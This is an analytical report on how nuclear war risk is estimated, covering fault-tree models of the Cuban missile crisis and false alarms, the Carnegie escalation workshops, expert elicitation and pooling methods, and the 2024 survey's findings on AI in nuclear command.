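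Splitting the start of the crisis into two steps adds less than it seems to. If a historian found ten possible triggers instead of three, the first step would rise to 20 percent a year and the second would fall to one in ten. The product would still be 2 percent, because both versions are based on one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. The result therefore depends mostly on the step from crisis to nuclear use. Hellman's reason for discounting the low estimates of that step is only partly convincing, because Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes either, so his higher figure was no better informed than Bundy's. Using Bundy's 1 percent as the bottom of the range would lower the minimum risk of nuclear use tenfold, to 0.02 percent a year.

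Hellman calls his result a lower bound because he left out every crisis that did not involve Cuba. But it is a lower bound only if he did not overestimate the probabilities of the steps he included.

*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the nuclear risk before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from about 1.1 to 17 percent. Even at 17 percent a year, there would be a 58 percent chance of no nuclear use in three years of war. The absence of nuclear use is therefore only weak evidence against Hellman's estimate.

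### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. They based the steps in their model on the US warning procedure. When one sensor system shows a possible missile, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference with the president, who decides whether to launch. The model treats Russian procedures as roughly equivalent.

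The rate of mistaken launches per year, $x$, is

$$x = \sum_i x_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the yearly number of false alarms of type $i$ and each $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one of the remaining safeguards fails to stop such an alarm. The types are ordinary false alarms confirmed by two kinds of sensor, single-sensor warnings that nobody explains in time during a crisis, and terrorist nuclear attacks that look like an attack by the other country. The main inputs vary widely in quality.

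| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's work on Cuban crises |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Number of ordinary false alarms | Varies by year | US counts from 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to explain a single-sensor warning | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch on a mistaken warning in calm times | 33% on average | One case, in 1995 |
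| Chance that they launch on one during a crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

In 1995, Russian early warning identified a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from a US submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. For launch decisions, Barrett and colleagues used the same prior as Laplace's rule, which gives an average launch probability of one half when there are no cases to learn from. One case without a launch lowers that average to one third.

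They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The average yearly risk was about 2 percent and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

These results depend heavily on the launch figures, for which there is almost no evidence. If leaders would launch on only 1 percent of mistaken warnings in both calm and crisis, the average risk would drop from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out only a yearly risk above about 8 percent, so we can't tell from the historical record which estimate is right. Their median is close to Hellman's rough figure of 1 percent a year for war from all causes, but both estimates use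 Hellman's crisis rate, so they are not independent.

The model is more useful for showing why decision time matters. If staff need $y$ minutes on average to explain a warning and leaders have $w$ minutes to decide, the chance that the warning is still unexplained at the deadline is $e^{-w/y}$. US leaders in a crisis might have about 20 minutes if the warning concerns land-based missiles, so if explaining a warning takes 3.5 minutes on average, 0.3 percent of warnings would still be unexplained. For missiles from a submarine near the coast, leaders might have 3.25 minutes, and 40 percent would be unexplained. Barrett and colleagues did not consider AI, but software that halved the average time needed to explain a warning would reduce the 40 percent to 16 percent.

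The model may also understate the value of removing false alarms. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that a confirmed false alarm reaches the president from the number of earlier ones that did not. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that the procedure for stopping them works, so the estimated chance goes up. Halving the number of alarms therefore cuts the estimated risk by less than half, even if the procedure works equally well.

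### The Carnegie workshops

James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used to think it was better to look for ways to reduce the risk of nuclear use than to estimate it. In a 2023 essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, he wrote that the war in Ukraine had convinced him that forecasting was valuable, though he still thought it was difficult. Fear of escalation was shaping US policy, so officials were already relying on some view of how likely it was. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in autumn 2022 US intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson.

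Acton then tested such estimates with his colleagues Kwong and Bartoux in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). They held three one-day workshops in 2024, on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters, and two attended more than one workshop.

Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, the United States announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft, the allies destroy the missile battery, and North Korea retaliates against an air base. Participants then estimated how each crisis might escalate through six thresholds.

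| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis, with 25 deaths |
| 1 | 100 additional deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

The definitions are broad, so the study's figures are not estimates of nuclear catastrophe. Threshold 3 includes a nuclear test outside the adversary's territory, even if it kills nobody. The study treats threshold 5 as all-out nuclear war, although a single explosion high above Hawaii would count.

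Every participant had to estimate the five moves from one threshold to the next, and could add any of the ten moves that skip thresholds. Let $p(m,n)$ be the probability that a conflict at threshold $m$ goes directly to threshold $n$. The probability $R_n$ of ever reaching threshold $n$ is then

$$R_0 = 1 \qquad\qquad R_n = \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} R_m\,p(m,n)$$

Sixteen possible paths lead from the initial crisis to threshold 5. Participants discussed the reasons for escalation together but kept their estimates private, so that nobody would adjust theirs towards someone else's.

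The participants' estimates varied so widely that the researchers could not tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous. In one of the China crises, the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching threshold 5 were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If that crisis began afresh every second, all-out war would follow after about 11 seconds on one participant's figures and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe on another's. Participants' fields of expertise had no relationship with the probabilities they gave.

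A much smaller disagreement about each step can produce a large one about the total. Suppose two experts think that a conflict must cross five thresholds in order, and one gives each step a 10 percent chance while the other gives each 1 percent. Their totals are

$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \qquad\qquad 0.01^5 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

A tenfold difference at each of the five steps becomes a 100,000-fold difference overall. For the overall estimates to differ by twenty orders of magnitude, the experts would have to differ 10,000-fold at every step. Some of that gap has little practical meaning, because 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a quadrillion both mean "practically never". The Carnegie Endowment study does treat the gap between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion as meaningful, because skilled forecasters usually mean something different by 10 percent than by 1 percent.

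Participants also disagreed about how escalation would happen. Each seemed confident, although most had stressed during the discussions how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis. On average, they placed 70 to 75 percent of the probability of all-out war on a single favoured path, compared with about 6 percent if all sixteen paths were equally likely. Yet in each crisis the group had between five and eight different favourites. In one North Korean crisis, one participant gave a 99.999 percent chance that all-out war, if it came, would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would come through every threshold in turn.

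They were more alike in their optimism about stopping a nuclear war after the first explosion. In about two thirds of cases, they rated a war as most likely to end after regional use by the adversary, less likely after US use, and least likely after an attack on a US state. But they disagreed about how much the original quarrel would still matter by then. About half kept the same view across all four crises of whether a nuclear war could be controlled, while the others' views depended on how the crisis had begun.

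The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to real uncertainty about escalation and not to their method. The range of favoured paths supports this view, but the method probably contributed. Some participants arrived not knowing what a conditional probability was and continued to struggle with the idea. Participants estimated the individual moves, and the researchers calculated the totals, so a participant's estimates may have produced a total that they would have rejected if asked for it directly. Asking the same people for both the individual estimates and the total would show how much of the spread comes from multiplication.

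### How multiplication can mislead

A fault tree includes only the paths that somebody thought of, and a missing shortcut can add more risk than the whole main path. The ladder with a 10 percent chance at each of five steps has a total of 1 in 100,000. If the crisis also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jumping straight to the top, the total is eleven times higher. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* finds several possible sources of escalation in the Cuban missile crisis, including incomplete information, inappropriate action by subordinates and simple missteps. A fault tree drawn in the White House in October 1962 would have left out the submarine torpedoes because nobody there knew about them.

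Omissions lower the total, but a published estimate may still not be too low, because other inputs may be too high. Barrett and colleagues think they probably overestimated some failure rates in their own model, but that the many failures they left out may make the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any particular figure.

Another error is to treat steps that share a cause as independent. Suppose that a false alarm reaches the president only if satellite software, radar software and an intelligence assessment all confirm it, and that each does so one time in 100. If their errors are independent, all three fail together once in a million false alarms. But suppose the same AI model supplies all three, and a tenth of each one's errors come from a flaw in that model that makes all three fail at once. They then fail together about once in 1,000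 false alarms, a thousand times as often. Each still fails one time in 100, so testing them separately would not reveal the increase.

Long before modern AI, a single cause could make several safeguards fail together. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account that the US warning centre gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a tense period the intelligence might already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor would be enough to produce that warning. A sensor that stopped working could also count as evidence of attack, since the enemy might have disabled it. Barrett and colleagues allow for part of this by using different probabilities in crisis and calm, but they assume that ordinary false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, although jamming or unusual military activity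 might well make them more frequent.

Independence can also fail because an expert is unsure what kind of leaders are in charge. Suppose leaders are equally likely to be cautious, with a 1 percent chance of escalating at each step, or reckless, with a 19 percent chance. The average chance at the first step is 10 percent, and multiplying five such averages gives 1 in 100,000. But if the leaders take the first step, they are probably reckless, and the chance of the second step rises to about 18 percent. The correct chance of all five steps is about 1 in 8,000, or twelve times the simple product. An expert therefore has to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened, including what could be inferred from them about the leaders.

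Splitting a step into more stages can also lower its estimated probability, even when the split adds no information. An expert who gives a step a 10 percent chance might split it into two stages and give each 20 percent, which sounds cautious but lowers the chance of the whole step to 4 percent. Each stage would need about 32 percent to keep the total at 10. Comparing the product with a direct estimate of the whole step can reveal the inconsistency, though not which estimate is right.

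### What still holds when the totals are in dispute

The Carnegie Endowment study also measured how much the chance of all-out war would fall if one move on the ladder became slightly less likely. Its "return on risk reduction investment" is the percentage fall in the probability of reaching threshold 5 when the probability of a given move falls by 1 percent. Because the total is a sum of products, this equals the share of the risk that passes through the move:

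$$\text{return}(m,n) = \frac{\text{probability of reaching 5 by paths that use the move from } m \text{ to } n}{\text{total probability of reaching 5}}$$

The expert who gives each of five successive steps a 10 percent chance and the expert who gives each a 1 percent chance therefore both get a return of 1 for every step, although their total probabilities differ 100,000-fold. Disagreement about which paths exist does change the returns. If the first expert adds the shortcut, with its 1 in 10,000 chance, the shortcut has a return of 0.91 and each ordinary step has a return of only 0.09.

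The rankings of these returns were fairly consistent across the three workshops. The moves with the highest returns were from US nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from regional nuclear use by the adversary to US use, and from a nuclear alert to regional use. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because participants had to give figures for the moves between neighbouring thresholds but could leave out the shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured step-by-step escalation. They also attribute the high rank of the upper steps partly to their choice of all-out war as the outcome. If the aim were to prevent any nuclear use, every move above threshold 3 would have a return of zero.

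A step with a high return can still be hard to prevent. When the researchers told participants which step had the highest return, based on the participants' own figures, many struggled to name a practical way to make it less likely. The calculation also assumes that a conflict stops if that step is blocked, but it might escalate by another path.

The study's most practical suggestion is to prevent early nuclear alerts. Participants' figures implied that if an alert occurred, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance it would come before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Preventing a move straight from the initial crisis to an alert had a relatively high return. Governments can also learn from past alerts, whereas there has never been a nuclear exchange between two nuclear-armed states.

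Researchers can also use the false-alarm model to compare policies without determining the total risk. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries credibly moved their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall to about a third of its current level, or to a tenth if leaders would never believe a warning in calm times. They also find that keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time would roughly halve the risk. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while forces are at lower alert.

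In these comparisons, the disputed chance that a leader would launch appears in both worlds and largely cancels out. It would also cancel out for an AI system that only helped staff explain warnings faster. If the system also advised the president, the chance of launch could differ between the two worlds, and someone would have to estimate that difference.

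## Asking experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities

Models that break nuclear war into steps still need human judgement for the steps that have never happened. An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to express such judgements as probabilities. Researchers ask for numbers because words can hide disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had a 30 percent chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Williams and colleagues recount this episode and cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

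### How an elicitation works

Researchers start by fixing the outcome, period and comparison so that events can settle the question. For example, they could ask for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people between 2028 and 2037 if all nine nuclear-armed states keep machine learning out of early warning from the start of that period. Participants then estimate the probability of the same outcome if all nine states use it. At most one of these conditions can be met, so events can settle at most one of the two questions.

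Small errors in wording can spoil the results. In a 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked whether countries' scores on a democracy index would change by a certain amount, which they gave as 0.3 in one place and 0.03 in another. Participants therefore answered different questions, and the researchers had to leave out the results.

Estimates can also depend on how forecasters divide up the possible outcomes. Peter and Josh, two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, warn against starting from the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. Under that assumption, a forecaster who lists only "contained" and "large-scale nuclear war" starts with a 50 percent chance of large-scale war. Splitting "contained" into five outcomes, such as one battlefield, one region or the whole of Ukraine, lowers that starting estimate to 17 percent without any new evidence.

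Each participant then makes an estimate alone, as in the Carnegie Endowment workshops, so that nobody copies the first number they hear or defers to the most senior person. Participants also write down their reasons. Next, the group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, preferably without names, and discusses them. Participants then revise their estimates in private, and the researchers pool them into one probability.

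The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the discussion with correspondence. A facilitator collects participants' answers, sends round an anonymous summary and asks for new answers, often until they stop changing much. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut US arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but the highest final answer was only about twice the lowest. This shows that feedback can bring experts' estimates closer together, but not that the final estimates were accurate.

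The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets participants talk to each other. They research the question, give a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate, discuss the differences, and then estimate again in private, without having to agree. Delphi protects better against a dominant speaker, but IDEA makes it easier to discover that two people have understood the question differently. IDEA looks better suited to questions about AI in nuclear command, because specialists in missile warning and in machine learning each know things the other needs to ask about.

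Discussion doesn't always bring people's views closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

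The written reasons still helped to explain the disagreement. The nuclear experts' median probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 was 8 percent, twice the superforecasters' 4 percent. Their median for human extinction was 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. More research on escalation would do little to settle a disagreement about nuclear winter.

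Forecasters can also work much faster. A speaker in the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* describes how a forecasting group called Swift supplied forecasts within 12 hours during tensions between India and Pakistan and during the conflict between Israel and Iran. The group divided a conflict into earlier events that decision-makers could watch for.

### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent. The mean is 7.0 percent and the median, or middle value, is 1 percent. Another method is the geometric mean of odds, which turns each probability $p$ into odds of $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

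$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{4}} \approx \frac{1}{73.4} \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{74.4} \approx 1.3\%$$

The same three people's estimates could produce a headline figure of 1 percent or 7 percent, depending on the method. If one expert changed their mind, that would also affect the figure differently under each method.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
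|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. It is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the three experts is correct but has no idea which, because the chance of catastrophe is then the average of their estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold difference the same weight whether the estimates are high or low, so a very low estimate can reduce it a lot. A single estimate of zero makes it zero, which is a problem in practice because two experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at exactly zero.

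Williams and colleagues use the median because it is simple and extreme answers barely affect it. They add that in the 2022 tournament it never gave the highest or lowest estimate of the pooling methods they compared. However, the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. A government that set its spending in proportion to the risk would spend seven times as much if it used the mean in the example instead of the median.

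### Surveys before 2024

Researchers have asked specialists about nuclear war since at least the end of the Cold War. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) draws on surveys from 1988 and 1997 that asked about nuclear war over periods of up to 100 years. The table gives the 1997 results and those of a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, a 2015 poll by the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) and the 2022 tournament. The last column converts each median into a constant yearly risk.

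| Survey | Participants | Outcome | Period | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
| Tetlock, 1997 | 23 non-experts | Same | 50 years | 30% | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
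| Tournament, 2022 | 37 superforecasters | One nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | To end of 2030 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 13 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | To end of 2050 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | To end of 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the outcomes being estimated. The estimated yearly risk is between 0.5 and 2.2 percent for smaller nuclear use, and 0.2 percent or less for wars that would kill tens or hundreds of millions. The 29 percent from 1997 and the 5 percent from 2015 refer to different events over different periods, so they don't show that experts became less worried. The PS21 result is also uncertain, because Williams and colleagues report it as 5 percent over 25 years in one place and as 6.8 percent by 2030 in another.

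The 2022 figures suggest indirectly that the nuclear experts did not expect AI to make nuclear war much more likely. Their medians for the death of more than 10 percent of humanity were 1 percent by 2030, 3.4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100. These imply a yearly risk of about 0.12 percent until 2050 and 0.10 percent afterwards, but the yearly risk should have risen if they had expected a large effect from AI. The experts may have expected AI's good and bad effects to cancel out, or simply extended a constant rate into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the effect of "transformative AI" on nuclear risk among the uncertainties that forecasters raised, which suggests that many had no settled view.

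### The 2024 survey

The largest survey of experts on nuclear risk is by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to prevent nuclear conflict. Williams and colleagues began by interviewing specialists about what would change their minds. Between March and August 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed a questionnaire on risks, and nearly all completed another on policies. To qualify as an expert, a person needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. To get a range of views, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree.

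The median participant spent nine hours on the questions and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, far more effort than most surveys require. But the researchers describe no stage at which participants discussed and revised their estimates, so the survey was not a full elicitation like IDEA.

The main question asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

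| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the experts' median is about 0.25 percent a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 percent. Both are below the 0.6 to 1.2 percent from the Jeffreys prior and Laplace's rule, as expected, since those two methods give the same figure for a catastrophe as for a single explosion.

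The experts disagreed with each other by more than the gap between the two medians. A quarter of them gave 18.5 percent or more, and another quarter gave 1 percent or less. Together with the experts' median, these figures imply a mean above 6 percent, even if everyone gave the lowest answer possible for their quarter of the group. Neither age nor years of experience explained the differences. Experts who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile tended to give higher estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

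Participants with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with low estimates stressed that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on major cities. On average, participants divided the risk of a catastrophe fairly evenly among several rivalries, with the one between Russia and NATO the most likely source.

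They also estimated the chance of various events before 2030 and how much each event would change their forecast of catastrophe by 2045. The table gives medians. A multiplier of 1 means no change.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear use | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent nuclear use | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
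| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Over 500 deaths in a year of US-Russian fighting | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

The superforecasters' estimates of nuclear use were much lower in 2024 than in 2022. In 2022 they gave a 4 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030. In 2024 their medians for deliberate and inadvertent use before 2030 added up to only 0.6 percent, even though an explosion that killed nobody would count. The later forecasts covered a shorter period, and many of the forecasters may have been different people. The timing probably mattered too, because the 2022 tournament ended in October, when fear of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine was high.

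The survey was only in English, and very few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas. Most experts worked at universities or think tanks, so the results are weak evidence of what people inside governments and armed forces believe. The researchers acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts think stronger nuclear forces would reduce the risk.

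The study later became the basis for an academic article. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* is the abstract of a seminar on the article, held on 21 October 2025 according to Harvard Kennedy School. The article has the same medians of 5 and 1 percent, so it is not an independent estimate.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Probabilities have to be consistent with one another, and researchers can check this long before they know whether the forecasts were right. Take the experts' medians for Taiwan. They gave catastrophe a 5 percent chance overall and an invasion a 25 percent chance, and an invasion would multiply their forecast of catastrophe by 2.3, to 11.5 percent. The overall risk must be the average of the risks with and without an invasion, weighted by how likely each is:

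$$5\% = 0.25\times 11.5\% + 0.75\times x \qquad\qquad x \approx 2.8\%$$

The medians are therefore consistent only if the risk without an invasion is 2.8 percent. Someone who gave these answers but thought the risk would stay at 5 percent if China did not invade would be contradicting themselves.

The figure of 2.3 compares the risk if there is an invasion with the overall forecast, which already includes a 25 percent chance of one. A relative risk in the usual sense would compare it with the risk if there is no invasion, which gives 11.5 divided by 2.8, or about four.

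The chance of an event also limits its multiplier. If an invasion has a 25 percent chance, the multiplier cannot be more than 4, because at 4 all of the risk comes from futures with an invasion. A quarter of the experts who answered the question gave a multiplier of 5.5 or more, which is consistent only if they put the chance of an invasion at 18 percent or less.

Williams and colleagues looked for a simpler contradiction, in which a participant said that both an event and its absence would raise their forecast. They dropped forecasts that contained this contradiction or conflicted with the participant's written reasons. This removed fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped.

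Another comparison shows why this check works better on individuals than on medians. If one person had given all the Taiwan figures, and an invasion caused the whole difference in risk, it would account for 0.25 × (11.5 − 2.8), or 2.2 of the 5 percentage points, which is more than 40 percent of the total. Yet when experts divided responsibility for a future catastrophe among rivalries, the median share for China and the United States was only 10 to 15 percent. The gap might arise because an invasion would make nuclear war elsewhere more likely, or because it would be a sign of a more dangerous world. But the medians also come from different groups, since only 36 experts gave a multiplier for Taiwan while all 110 divided responsibility among rivalries. A better survey would show participants what their own answers implied and let them revise.

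### What the 2024 survey found about AI

One of the six general policies in the survey concerned AI in nuclear command systems. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear-armed, would develop a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI models in these systems and agree to a moratorium on high-risk ones. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, while the median superforecaster thought it would reduce it by 7 percent.

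About four in five participants thought the policy would reduce the risk, and none thought it would increase it. The experts rated it as highly as having every nuclear-armed state review how its weapons might be used by mistake, and rated only a crisis communications network better, at 0.75. They also considered it the most likely of the six policies to happen, giving it a 20 percent chance, while the superforecasters gave it 9 percent.

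Applying the headline reduction of 20 percent to the headline risk of 5 percent would remove one percentage point, but the median expert's own answers implied a reduction of only half a point. The two results can differ because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another.

The policies' benefits also overlap. Multiplying the experts' six medians gives 0.35, but their median for all six policies as a package was 0.5. They apparently thought the other policies would achieve some of the AI policy's benefits anyway.

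The experts' 0.8 is consistent with AI either raising or lowering nuclear risk overall, because the policy would remove only high-risk models and leave the helpful ones in place. We therefore can't divide 1 by 0.8 to get 1.25 and conclude that AI raises the risk by a quarter. Suppose the risk is 5 percent with AI as expected and 4 percent with the policy, which gives the ratio of 0.8. If the risk with no AI in nuclear command would be 6 percent, because early warning would be worse, then AI lowers the risk overall. If it would be 3 percent, AI raises the risk by two thirds.

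The policy also leaves out much of what AI could change. It does not cover India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, or AI outside nuclear command, such as drones that track submarines. It combines a moratorium with cooperation between rivals, and that cooperation might reduce the risk even if the moratorium had no effect. The researchers strengthened the question by telling participants to count only the policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the states.

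Another question concerned the loss of a secure second-strike force, one of the most feared results of better tracking technology. Participants considered a future in which most of a panel of experts agreed, at the start of 2030, that the missile submarines of China, Russia or the United States had become significantly less reliable for retaliation than in 2024. The median forecast of catastrophe did not change under this scenario.

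That result is surprising, because many theorists expect a state that fears for its submarines to be quicker to fire. But the change in the question was fairly modest. The researchers' example of "significantly less reliable" was military experts being only 75 percent as confident in their submarines as they were five years earlier. Transparent oceans, which are likely by the 2050s according to an Australian National University analysis in the background material, would be a much larger change. A state would also still have its other nuclear forces.

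Experts can also disagree strongly when their median multiplier is 1. That was the median for an accidental nuclear explosion, but 49 percent of the experts would have raised their forecast and roughly 15 percent would have lowered it. Some of those who would have lowered it thought the shock might prompt governments to act. Williams and colleagues report a similar lack of consensus about the direction of the effect for the submarine question and several others. If the experts who would raise their forecasts would raise them by a large amount, the mean multiplier could be well above 1.

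Neither the submarine result nor the policy result is an estimate of AI's total effect. The submarine result covers one pathway over less than six years, and better tracking could come from new sensors as well as from AI. The submarine question also lacked the policy question's instruction to count only what the event would cause.

### Surveys of AI risk in general

More recent forecasts compare worlds with different amounts of AI progress, though not for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Participants considered AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity (about 800 million people), 80 times the threshold in the 2024 nuclear survey.

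In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2100, the estimates were 2 and 10 percent.

The fivefold increase does not measure AI's effect on nuclear risk. The published highlights do not separate nuclear war from other causes of death, such as engineered diseases. The figure also counts only AI-related catastrophes and leaves out any that AI prevents, so a system that stopped a nuclear war by recognising a false alarm would not lower it.

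A forecast of catastrophe from every cause would include such benefits. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put this total risk at 15 percent by 2100. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30 percent of the total to AI. Dividing an AI-related risk of 2 percent by that share suggests a total of about 7 percent. Total risk would then roughly double from the slow scenario to the rapid one, a much smaller increase than fivefold. This is only a rough calculation from medians, and worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from those with slow progress in ways that AI did not cause.

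Researchers could come much closer to estimating AI's effect on nuclear risk by combining the two designs. They would ask nuclear and AI experts for the probability that nuclear weapons kill 10 million people under slow AI progress and under rapid AI progress. As in the 2024 policy questions, they would tell the experts to count only the differences that AI would cause.

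## How far such probabilities can be trusted

Good survey design doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of AI's effect on nuclear risk. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days of weather. But a nuclear catastrophe has never happened, so we have to judge how well people forecast one from their forecasts on other questions.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. If $f$ is the forecast probability, and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the scores are

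$$\text{Brier} = (f-x)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = \begin{cases} -\ln f & \text{if the event happens} \\ -\ln(1-f) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Under both scoring rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

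The rules differ most when probabilities are small. The table shows what three forecasters would score on an event with a true probability of 1 percent.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Brier, average | Log, no event | Log, event | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0180 | 0.105 | 2.3 | 0.127 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.00998 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.070 |

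If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the average Brier score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$. A perfect forecaster still scores $p(1-p)$, so $(f-p)^2$ is the penalty for error. When the true probability is 1 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent adds 0.009², or about 0.00008. That raises the score by less than 1 percent, so a forecaster who understates the danger tenfold scores almost as well as a perfect one. Overstating it tenfold adds 0.0081, a hundred times as much.

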